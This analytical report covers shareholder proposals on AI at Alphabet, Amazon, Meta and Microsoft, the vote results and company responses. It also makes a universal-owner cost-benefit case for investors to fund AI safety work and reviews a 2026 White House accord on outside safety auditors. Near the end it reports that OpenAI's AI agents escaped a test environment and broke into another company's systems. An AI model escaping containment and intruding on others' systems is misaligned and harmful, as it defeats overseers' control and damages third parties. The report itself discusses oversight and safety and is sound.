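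Ending the rule would change few decisions at Alphabet and Meta, because the founders already defeat every proposal they oppose. But it could remove the annual vote count that shows how many outside shareholders disagree with them. Shareholders at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would lose their cheapest way to ask a specific question about AI, though they could still vote against directors.

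## How have AI proposals fared, and what did companies do in response?

Shareholders at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rejected every AI proposal they voted on between 2024 and 2026. Support fell after 2024, then held steady in 2026 for requests that shareholders repeated. Companies mostly replied that they already disclose enough. A few created a committee or released more information, but votes on AI were probably not the main reason.

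### What shareholders have asked for

Most AI proposals are requests for a report on a particular risk. The table groups the main ones by subject. The first figure is the share of votes in favour, and the figure in brackets is independent support at companies where insiders' votes make a difference. The 2024 results come from *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a 15-proposal study for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics. The later results come from company vote counts and Glass Lewis, and their bracketed figures are estimates.

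| Subject | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 (latest vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Meta 17% (54%), Alphabet 18% (46%), Microsoft 19% | Alphabet 9% (29%) |
| Training data | Microsoft 36% | Microsoft 13%, Alphabet 12% (38%), Meta 10% (33%) |
| Human rights | Alphabet 19% (48%), Meta 14% (46%) | Microsoft 26% |
| Energy and climate | Microsoft 10% | Amazon 18%, Alphabet 7% (23%), Meta 7% (22%) |
| Workforce | Chipotle 19% | Amazon 0.001% |
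| Board oversight | Amazon 10% (11%), Alphabet 7% (19%) | Alphabet 4% (12%) |

Broad requests for openness about AI did best in 2024. A proposal for a report on how Netflix uses and oversees AI won 43% of the vote, and a similar proposal at Apple won 38%. Glass Lewis thinks the proposals at media companies probably grew out of the 2023 strikes by actors and writers. Since then, nearly all AI proposals have been at technology companies. According to ARY News' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026), exceptions include a June 2026 proposal at Walmart on how AI affects workers' well-being, which investors rejected.

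The filers come from both sides of American politics. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social and environmental issues, led the 2024 misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet. It wanted the companies to measure how well their safeguards worked, and told ESG Investor that "qualitative assurances aren't enough" (*AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*). *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that the environmental group As You Sow, two faith-based investors and Trillium Asset Management filed the 2026 proposals on data centres and climate targets.

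The training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. It asked each company to assess how using outside data improperly to build AI could put its business and "public welfare" at risk. Conservative groups filed 152 proposals on all subjects in 2026, 13% more than the year before (Westcott, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, 2026). Most of their proposals get little support. Those on social issues at technology companies averaged 2% of the vote in 2026 (Cooley, *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*, 2026). At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, a request for a report on generative AI's bias against religious or political views won 0.7%. The training-data proposals did better because mainstream investors share the concern and, in 2026, the proxy adviser ISS supported them.

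### Proposals on catastrophic risk

None of the 15 proposals that Stewart and Meng studied was about catastrophic risk, loss of control or spending on safety research. The 31 shareholder proposals that went to a vote at Microsoft's 2025 meeting and the 2026 meetings of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta did not address these topics either. Shareholders may still have raised them at other companies, or in proposals that never reached the ballot. Amazon, for instance, excluded a proposal on "responsible AI" in 2026.

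Some existing requests could be adapted. Arjuna's demand for evidence that safeguards work would make as much sense for tests of dangerous capabilities as it does for misinformation. A proposal at Alphabet to make a board committee responsible for AI was one of the least popular, but it would need even less adapting, because someone on the board would have to check whether managers were following the company's own policies.

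### Estimating independent support

At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, the training-data proposal received 1,511 million of the 12,370 million votes cast, including abstentions, or 12.2%. Alphabet does not publish results by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a firm that sells data from company filings, therefore assumes that holders of Class B shares cast all their 8,358 million votes against the proposal. Without those votes, support is

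1,511 / (12,370 − 8,358) = 38%

The assumption makes 38% an upper limit. Alphabet's directors and executives own about 92% of Class B, and the other holders may not have voted with them. If those other holders did not vote, support among the remaining votes was 32%. If they all voted in favour, support among Class A votes was 21%.

The same method gives 96% for Alphabet's proposal on equal voting rights, well above the 76% calculated earlier on the assumption that Class A holders were as likely to vote as the founders. A figure so high may also mean that a few Class B holders supported equal voting.

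The training-data proposal at Meta received 504 million of 4,969 million votes, or 10.1%, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Mr. CorpGov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that support rises to 33% after removing 3,419 million votes, a number that matches Mark Zuckerberg's holding.

### Has support really fallen?

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Stewart and Meng's average of 30% is much higher mainly because it counts only independent votes. It also includes companies such as Apple and Netflix, and it stops in March 2025. The same 15 proposals averaged about 20% when insiders' votes were included.

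Glass Lewis's 2024 figure may exaggerate the decline. Stewart and Meng list six AI proposals at the three companies that year, which averaged only about 14% of all votes. Glass Lewis includes proposals indirectly related to AI, so it presumably counted a different set.

The drop in support from 2025 to 2026 came from a change in the mix of proposals. Support for the training-data request went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Proposals on data centres and climate averaged 10.9% support at the three companies, up from 10.5% the year before, according to Westcott. The training-data and data-centre proposals made up five of the ten AI proposals in 2026, and the other five averaged about 4%.

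One of those five, the request for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon, won 0.001% support. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals on Amazon's ballot, but Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that shareholders presented five at the meeting. The council proposal was therefore raised from the floor after most investors had voted by proxy, so hardly any of them had a chance to vote on it. Glass Lewis nevertheless treats the result as evidence that investors are reluctant to override boards on AI. Without this proposal, average support in 2026 is 8.5%.

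Support fell between 2024 and 2026, even for similar requests. At Alphabet, it halved for a report on AI misinformation and nearly halved for giving the audit committee responsibility for AI. Average independent support also fell, from 37% for the six proposals in 2024 to about 20% for the ten in 2026, on the estimates above. Without the floor proposal and the four on energy and water, subjects missing from the 2024 group, the 2026 average is 26%. By this rough calculation, the change in the mix of proposals explains about six points of the 17-point fall, and weaker support for the remaining subjects explains about eleven.

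A change at ISS probably contributed. ISS backed 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10% in 2025, according to Westcott. In 2026, social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it did not, according to Cooley. Some of that gap exists because ISS tends to back proposals that investors would have liked anyway. But the timing is consistent with ISS having some influence, and it opposed Alphabet's 2026 proposals on misinformation and board oversight.

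Votes at Microsoft also suggest that the decline is real. A proposal on the sourcing of AI data won 36% in December 2024, and a similar one on data usage won 13% a year later. Microsoft has one vote per share, so founders' votes cannot explain the difference, although the change in wording might explain some of it.

### Which investors vote in favour

Stewart and Meng also examined how 35 asset managers voted on the 15 proposals. On average, the 15 European managers supported 77% of them and the 20 American managers supported 30%. Amundi, Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Nordea supported all 15. BlackRock supported one, and Vanguard and State Street supported none.

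This is better evidence than Majority Action had for its view that European investors are ahead on AI, though the managers Stewart and Meng selected may not be typical of either place. American firms also differ widely. Fidelity, MFS and Principal each backed more than 70% of the proposals they voted on, so nationality alone does not explain the caution of the three largest index managers.

Managers that voted against AI proposals usually thought the company's policies or disclosures were already adequate, while others found a proposal too specific or burdensome. Stewart and Meng found no published explanation in which a manager dismissed the AI issue as immaterial. Many of these investors evidently accept that AI is a serious risk but trust the board to deal with it.

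### Why the audit committee proposal won only 3.7%

SHARE, the Canadian engagement group, filed a proposal at Alphabet for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. SHARE wanted the company to give its audit committee formal oversight of "the responsible development and deployment of artificial intelligence", according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Estimated independent support was 12%, so the founders' votes explain only part of the proposal's low support.

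The proposal probably lost support because it specified which committee should do the job. Investors can support a request for a report without telling directors how to organise their work. Glass Lewis believes shareholders do not want to override a board unless there is a clear problem and the proposed solution makes sense. It adds that they may have worried about overloading the audit committee, since audit committees keep taking on new subjects. Alphabet's audit committee met 13 times in 2025.

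Alphabet opposed the proposal, citing the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. An investor could reasonably conclude that AI oversight belonged with that committee instead. But the same three directors sit on both committees, so moving AI from one to the other does little to reduce their workload.

A similar proposal won only 7% in 2024, before the new committee existed, so the committee cannot be the whole explanation. L&G voted against the 2024 proposal, saying the existing board structure "appears adequate", even though its own policy asks companies to make a named director or committee responsible for AI. Aberdeen, another British manager, voted in favour. It pointed out that the committee's charter already listed other major risks and that adding AI would require little redrafting.

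L&G's vote suggests that an investor's published expectations are a poor guide to how it will vote. A company can often satisfy an investor by describing its current arrangements, even if they fall short of what the investor's policy appears to require.

### Microsoft's latest annual meeting

Shareholders rejected all six outside proposals at Microsoft's most recent meeting, on 5 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The next meeting is on 8 December 2026.

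| Request for a report on | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
| Human rights due diligence | 26.3% |
| AI data usage oversight | 13.4% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Censorship risks in Microsoft's European security programme | 0.8% |
| Censorship risks in generative AI | 0.7% |

GeekWire reported that the two human rights proposals at Microsoft followed a summer of criticism and protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. Meta's 2026 proposal on human rights due diligence won about 14% of independent votes, roughly half the share the Microsoft proposals won, possibly because Microsoft's critics could point to a documented case of misuse. If investors generally wait for such a case, a proposal about a catastrophe that has not yet happened will find it harder to win votes.

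Microsoft shareholders are due to vote on the due diligence proposal again on 8 December. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), it was filed by a Catholic order and 55 other shareholders, who together held more than $300 million of Microsoft shares. The previous year's 60 filers held $80 million. One of the new filers says that 56% of outside investors at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, voted for a human rights assessment of its products.

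### What companies did

Boards usually opposed AI proposals by citing existing policies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta argued that their climate disclosures already covered the data-centre request. Alphabet also cited its AI principles in response to the misinformation proposal and its governance frameworks in response to the training-data proposal. In Canada, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that Shopify's board called a proposal on responsible AI a "solution in search of a problem" before shareholders rejected it.

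Amazon left seven of the 13 shareholder proposals it received off its 2026 ballot, including the one on responsible AI. SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, accused the company of excluding proposals on AI and other subjects without meaningful discussion and urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible. Those directors still received 90% to 94% of the votes, according to Westcott.

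Shareholder pressure may not have led Alphabet to create its Risk and Compliance Committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that SHARE's proposal did. The committee was in place eight months before shareholders voted, and the previous proposal on the subject had won just 7% of the vote. Sponsors usually file proposals for a June meeting in the preceding autumn or winter, so SHARE may not have filed its proposal when Alphabet created the committee.

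Alphabet more likely created the October committee because of a lawsuit. Press reports in mid-2025 described a settlement in which the company agreed to set up a board committee for risk and compliance, after shareholders sued its directors over antitrust problems. If the October committee came from that settlement, shareholders did cause the change, but through a lawsuit over antitrust. The committee gives Alphabet's board a natural place to oversee AI, but it met only once in 2025.

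Microsoft's response to the human rights campaign is also hard to credit mainly to shareholders. The company's first review did not identify misuse of its technology by the Israeli military. After journalists reported on the matter, a second review found that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Even Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the proposal, gives this sequence of events. Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026, six months after the 26% vote. Shareholders may have helped get the summary published, but they complain that it leaves out the review's methods and specific findings.

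The size of a vote does not seem to predict how a company responds. In 2024, proposals on misinformation won about half of the independent votes at Meta and Alphabet. Two years later, Vancity, a Canadian investor, was still asking Alphabet for a report on the subject, which suggests that Alphabet had not produced one that satisfied its critics. In early 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than a year after the first proposal for the board to oversee its AI principles. A request for a report on water use at Alphabet won only 1.5% of the vote in 2026, but Alphabet published a supplement to its meeting materials describing its commitments on water.

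Some filers see the requested report as secondary to other results. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the climate proposals were meant to get more clean energy built for AI, and that the exact percentage mattered less than drawing attention to the risk. The proposals could lead to more clean energy, but that effect is almost impossible to verify, and building clean power costs far more than writing a report.

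### Proposals withdrawn after an agreement

Vote counts leave out proposals that filers withdraw after a company agrees to something. Filers withdrew about a quarter of all environmental and social proposals in 2026, and some told Westcott's sources that companies had become more willing to negotiate. For example, Inspire Investing, the Christian firm behind the water proposal, targeted 38 companies on various subjects and withdrew or never filed nearly two dozen proposals after talks.

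Agreements about AI are harder to trace because neither side has to announce them. Open Text's charter change followed private talks with SHARE. It is much like the one Alphabet's shareholders voted down, although Open Text had less to lose by agreeing.

The clearest recent concession by a large AI company concerns the right to file proposals, not AI itself. Before the SEC moved to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals, the National Legal and Policy Center had filed a proposal asking Microsoft to preserve that right. The two sides settled in September 2026 (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*), and Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Shareholders can therefore file proposals asking Microsoft about catastrophic risk for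 at least one more year, even if the SEC abolishes its rule.

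## Do shareholders have a reason to press for costly long-run safety work?

Investors who own a small piece of nearly every company have a financial reason to want AI developers to prevent disasters, even if doing so lowers the developers' profits, because a disaster would damage their other holdings. This reason is much weaker for a founder whose wealth is in one company, and the asset managers who vote most shares would keep very little of the gain from preventing a disaster. The strength of the reason also depends on how likely a disaster is and how much safety spending would help, and investors cannot easily find out either.

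### The universal-owner argument

An investor who owns two competing burger chains loses little when one takes customers from the other. Owning more companies gives little protection against a banking crisis, which hits almost all of them at once. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) therefore argues that index funds should focus more on risks to the whole market, which finance theory calls systematic, and less on improving single companies. The risks he names are climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability.

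If an activist investor pushes a large bank to take more risk, the bank's share price might rise, but Gordon thinks an index fund should also consider what the bank's collapse would do to its other holdings. He acknowledges that the argument applies less directly to climate change, because no single company's emissions could set off a market-wide shock. An AI developer that lost control of a powerful system would be more like the bank, since one company's mistake might be enough to cause such a shock.

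Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that a diversified investor should want a company to stop harming others if the investor's share of the cost is smaller than the gain to the rest of its portfolio. In her example, BlackRock makes Exxon and Chevron cut their emissions by 40%, and both share prices fall by 20%. BlackRock's stakes lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard model of climate and the economy, Condon estimates that the cuts would save BlackRock's portfolio $9.7 billion in climate damage, leaving it $3.4 billion better off. She calls this an oversimplification, but it shows how an investor could gain by making one of its holdings less valuable.

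Some investors now apply this reasoning to AI. Railpen describes itself as a universal owner with a duty to act on risks, including those from AI, to the stability of national and international economies. PRI calls AI governance a "system-level" issue, though it reports that investors were largely absent from the United Nations' dialogue on the subject. ICCR's *Engaging Asset Managers to Responsibly Steward Fund Assets* (2025), a guide from a coalition of faith-based and other investors, lists questions for pension trustees to ask their asset managers about protecting the wider economy.

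### A break-even calculation

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose extra safety work would cost an AI developer $10 billion, and a disaster would cut $26 trillion from the value of the world's shares. An investor owns the same fraction of every company, including the developer. Write *w* for that fraction, *S* for the cost of the safety work, *L* for the loss in a disaster and *p* for the amount by which the work lowers the chance of one. The investor gains if

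w × p × L > w × S

The fraction *w* appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

p > S / L = $10 billion / $26 trillion ≈ 1 in 2,600

A pension fund that owns 1% of the global market and a saver with a few thousand dollars in a global index fund therefore have the same break-even point. Both gain if the safety work lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.04 percentage points.

The result changes for an investor who owns a larger percentage of the developer than of other companies. Suppose $1 trillion of the $26 trillion loss would fall on the developer's shares and $25 trillion on other companies' shares.

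| Holder | Share of the safety cost | Loss in a disaster | Break-even fall in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of 1% of every company | $100 million | $260 billion | 1 in 2,600 |
| Owner of 0.01% of every company | $1 million | $2.6 billion | 1 in 2,600 |
| Investor with 3% of the developer and 1% of everything else | $300 million | $280 billion | About 1 in 930 |
| Founder with 10% of the developer and no other shares | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
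| Manager of the 1% holding, paid a yearly fee of 0.1% | $100,000 a year in fees | $260 million a year in fees | 1 in 2,600, before the cost of engagement |

For the work to be worth funding on financial grounds, the founder needs it to be 26 times as effective as the broad investor needs it to be. If it lowered the chance of disaster by 1 in 500, the broad investor would want the developer to pay for it, but a founder who cared only about money would not. Founders also care about their reputations, families and own survival, so some may want much more safety work than their financial interest alone would justify.

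Investors who are tilted toward AI companies, owning a larger fraction of them than of other companies, matter because AI companies already make up much of the world's stock market. An ordinary index fund owns about the same fraction of each company, so it isn't tilted toward an AI developer, however large the developer is. A technology fund is tilted, and its clients have less reason than an index fund's clients to accept the cost of long-run safety work.

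### Why the manager may not act

The manager's fee cancels out in the same way as the size of the stake, so the manager and clients agree on whether the safety work is worthwhile. They disagree on whether to pay to persuade the developer to do it.

Suppose the work would lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000. Shareholders as a whole could expect to gain $26 billion, or $16 billion after the $10 billion cost. The clients, who own 1% of the market, would gain $160 million of that. If an engagement costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, they can expect $16 million from it, eight times the cost. Their manager can expect only $16,000 a year in extra fees, or $160,000 over ten years, so it would lose money by engaging. A manager five times as large could expect $800,000 over ten years, still less than the cost of the engagement.

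Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, argue that index managers' incentives also lead them to defer too much to company managers. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, are otherwise sceptical of the universal-owner argument, but they point out that the largest managers would still earn meaningful extra fees if they could reduce harm across a whole portfolio. In the example, the disaster would cost the manager $260 million a year, but the manager has only a weak incentive to engage because its engagement would probably fail and, even if it succeeded, would change the chance of disaster only slightly.

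An article on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog (2025) argues that engagement makes no sense for index funds because full diversification already hedges their portfolios. That is a good reason not to engage on matters that affect a single company, such as a burger chain's menu, but diversification cannot hedge against a disaster that would bring down most shares together.

Managers have to vote anyway, so they could at least vote in line with the universal-owner argument. Gordon thinks index managers should mostly respond to other shareholders' proposals, support disclosure and publish their voting principles.

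Shareholders who want safety work might also need to protect cautious boards. *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that activist investors will press companies to use AI for growth and lower costs, with less concern about regulation or the effects on workers. If an activist pressed an AI developer in this way after it delayed a release for safety reasons, an index fund could simply vote with the board.

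### How likely is the disaster?

A purely financial investor should want the developer to spend the $10 billion on safety work only if it would lower the chance of a disaster by at least 1 in 2,600. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, even removing the danger completely would not be enough to justify the spending. If it were 10%, the work would only have to remove about 0.4% of that risk.

Some serious people give estimates close to the higher figure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its methods for making models safe, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Investors who agreed with him would find $10 billion cheap, but most do not seem to invest as if they agree. In a survey cited by Majority Action, 96% of 800 institutional investors were investing in AI-related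 opportunities, and 75% expected a "profound increase in economic productivity" over the next decade.

That optimism also affects the cost of safety work. A universal owner holds shares in both the company that makes a new model and the companies that would use it. If safety work delayed the model and the companies using it missed out on $90 billion in gains, the total cost would be $100 billion and the break-even point would be 1 in 260. Research done alongside product development avoids most of this extra cost, but a long pause could make it very large.

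The break-even point also depends on when the loss would occur. Condon discounted future climate damage by 7% a year. At that rate, a $26 trillion loss ten years from now is equivalent to about $13 trillion today, which moves the break-even point to about 1 in 1,300. However, Gordon's argument assumes that investors dislike large market-wide losses more than the average outcome would imply, so they should accept somewhat less effective safety work than this calculation requires.

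### Harm to people who own no shares

The calculation counts deaths only if they lower share prices. A disaster in a poor country with few listed companies could kill many people and hardly change the result. Gordon recognises the general problem, noting that savers have interests apart from their portfolios, share ownership is concentrated among the wealthy, and much of the economy is privately held.

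*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) makes a similar point about climate change: index funds bear only a fraction of its cost to society, so they have very weak incentives to be ambitious about reducing it. The gap could be even wider for AI. If all the world's shares were worth $130 trillion, human extinction would cost shareholders that amount, five times the loss in the example. The break-even point would move only from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 13,000, although the harm would be incomparably worse. A society that valued its members' lives should want far more safety work than its shareholders would pay for.

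### Rivals who do not slow down

Condon's result depends on other oil companies not replacing the oil that Exxon and Chevron stop producing. Kahan and Rock calculate that BlackRock would lose money if rivals' extra production cancelled more than 35% of the benefit. They cite an estimate of about 50% for limits on American fossil fuel production. At that rate, the $9.7 billion saving falls to about $4.9 billion, leaving BlackRock roughly $1.4 billion worse off.

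The same thing could happen in AI. If rivals' responses cancelled half the reduction in risk, the $10 billion would have to reduce risk twice as much to break even. Risk could even increase if a reckless developer took a careful one's place. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each developer can slow its own work but not the others'. They report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace while recognising that democracies feel they must keep a lead over China.

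The universal-owner argument is stronger for safety research and monitoring than for a pause by one developer. Kahan and Rock note that an oil company could install energy-efficient windows without losing sales to rivals, because it would still produce as much oil. Better monitoring of a developer's own systems is similar, apart from the staff and computing it uses. Published safety research may even make rivals safer. A six-month pause is more like cutting oil production, since customers can go elsewhere. It makes more financial sense if the main rivals pause too.

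### Would the money buy safety?

Even an investor who accepts all the figures cannot confirm that a particular $10 billion programme would lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 2,600. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers' practices are so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify their published safety claims. A developer's reported safety spending could also include work that mainly makes its products more useful, such as training a model to follow instructions.

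*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) is more hopeful. It estimates that directing 1% of the world's managed assets towards responsible AI would mobilise about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy allocated to AI safety in 2023. It concedes that the two figures are not comparable. Someone who buys shares in a responsible company usually pays another shareholder, and none of that money goes to safety research. The paper also warns of "safety washing", in which companies improve their image without becoming safer, and proposes standard disclosures to prevent it.

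### Would the law allow the trade-off?

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in court that because most of Meta's shareholders are diversified, its directors had a duty to consider the harm Meta did to the rest of their portfolios. By this argument, a board that spends $10 billion for the benefit of other companies' shareholders could also be serving its own. McRitchie pointed out that Meta had cited $5 billion in safety spending on its platforms but had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

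The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024. The judge ruled that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company alone (Laster, 2024). A company can adopt a different duty in its certificate of incorporation, but Meta would need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to do that.

Gordon agreed that a court could not force Meta's directors to protect diversified investors, but in his reply to the ruling, *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he argued that directors may still choose to. Courts rarely second-guess well-informed business decisions made in good faith. An AI developer's board could also justify this choice more easily than an oil company's board, because a disaster could destroy the developer. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, directors must already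 weigh the interests of people outside the company.

Asset managers face a harder legal problem than boards. A firm such as BlackRock runs many funds and owes a separate duty to each fund's clients. In the example, a global index fund would gain from safety work that lowered the chance of disaster by 1 in 2,000, but a technology fund with three times the usual weight in the developer would lose. Condon recognises this conflict but thinks many pension funds escape it because they pay all their members from a single pool. Kahan and Rock expect managers to avoid openly sacrificing one company for the others and to present every request as good for the company itself, which would limit them to requests that cost little.

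Gordon (2023), in *Systematic Stewardship: It's Up to the Shareholders*, accepts that current politics also limit how far asset managers can go. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a legal risk in doing nothing, because a trustee who ignores a danger that experts have publicly named cannot later plead ignorance. The warning is reasonable, but they cite no case in which a court has held a trustee liable on that ground.

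### Requests an outsider could check

Investors have shown some interest in doing more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) describes six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries on what investors could aim for and what help they would need. Most worked in stewardship teams for listed shares, so they would need requests they could follow up without being AI researchers.

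Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful test for a company's answer. The answer should name the person who made the decision, give a date, include a number that someone else could measure, and either show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a system or admit that nobody has. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the test, but it requires no particular product.

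| Request | What an outsider could check | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | A statement after each major release with the test results, any exceptions and the name of the person who approved it | Low, unless the framework requires a delay |
| Hire outside auditors | Who they are, who pays them, what they could see and a summary of their findings | Moderate |
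| Set up an internal audit team | Whether it reports to the board and how many of its findings remain unresolved | Moderate |
| Report safety staff and safety's share of computing | Yearly figures under a fixed definition | Low to publish, high to increase |
| Link executive pay to safety | The pay terms in the company's annual filing | Low |
| Report how long building and checking took | The time spent on each before a major release | Low to publish, high if checking must take longer |
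| Show that someone can stop a release | The date of the last stop, or of a test that outsiders observed | Low to test, potentially very high to use |
| Spend a fixed amount on long-run safety | Audited accounts, with a definition of what counts | High |

Investors hardly need the universal-owner argument to justify cheap requests. A broad investor breaks even on a $10 million report if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 2.6 million. The founder in the earlier example breaks even at 1 in 100,000, so almost any shareholder who takes the danger seriously could support such a report. But a report can be cheap because it changes nothing, so investors should prefer reports that would reveal if a company had broken a promise.

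The best request for shareholders to make is a check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework, because the developer set that standard itself and would find it awkward to call the request intrusive. The findings are more believable if an outside auditor does the check. Internal auditors can follow up throughout the year, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how they could provide continuing oversight of catastrophic risks. But they can't replace an outside auditor, because they are the developer's employees.

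The share of computing that a developer devotes to safety is the most informative spending figure because developers always have other uses for their chips. The definition of safety work still needs to be fixed, or a company could raise the share by relabelling ordinary product work. Even an accurate figure shows only how much computing went to safety, not what the work achieved.

Executive pay is easy to check, but it is also easy to design badly. A bonus for having few safety incidents rewards executives who don't look for them. Bonuses for completing audits and fixing problems on time would be better. McRitchie complained that Meta's pay plans depended entirely on its financial performance. But Norway's sovereign fund voted against linking pay at Meta to child safety, so even a sympathetic investor may not support such a change.

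A spending requirement would address long-run safety most directly but would be the hardest to win. Investors would have to name an amount without knowing what it would achieve, and many refuse to back proposals that prescribe how a board should run the company.

### What the White House obtained

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In early December, they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire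 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Norway's fund asked companies for outside verification of their AI in August 2023. About nine weeks after six companies signed the accord, the White House got them to promise action by a set date. The White House could also reach companies whose founders can ignore a shareholder vote, and OpenAI, which has no listed shares. Because all six agreed to the same deadline, none had to worry that hiring an auditor would put it at a disadvantage to the other five. An investor pressing one developer at a time cannot offer that assurance.

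Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that missed the deadline would break a promise but not the law. A statute such as the EU's AI Act, which places legal obligations on developers of the most advanced models, gives a government more power. The accord's audits will be of little use if the auditors cannot see what they need or cannot report a serious problem to anyone outside the company.

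The government may not be the only reason the developers accepted auditors. Earlier in September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same access. Days before, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Neither developer had publicly traded shares at the time, so the pledges are evidence that staff, public criticism and a frightening incident can lead a developer to act without a shareholder vote.

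Shareholders could still make the accord more useful by asking the listed signatories to publish their auditors' names, what the auditors may inspect and a summary of the findings. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI and give every share one vote. Their shareholders could ask them to hire outside auditors on the same terms, which would cost far less than $10 billion.
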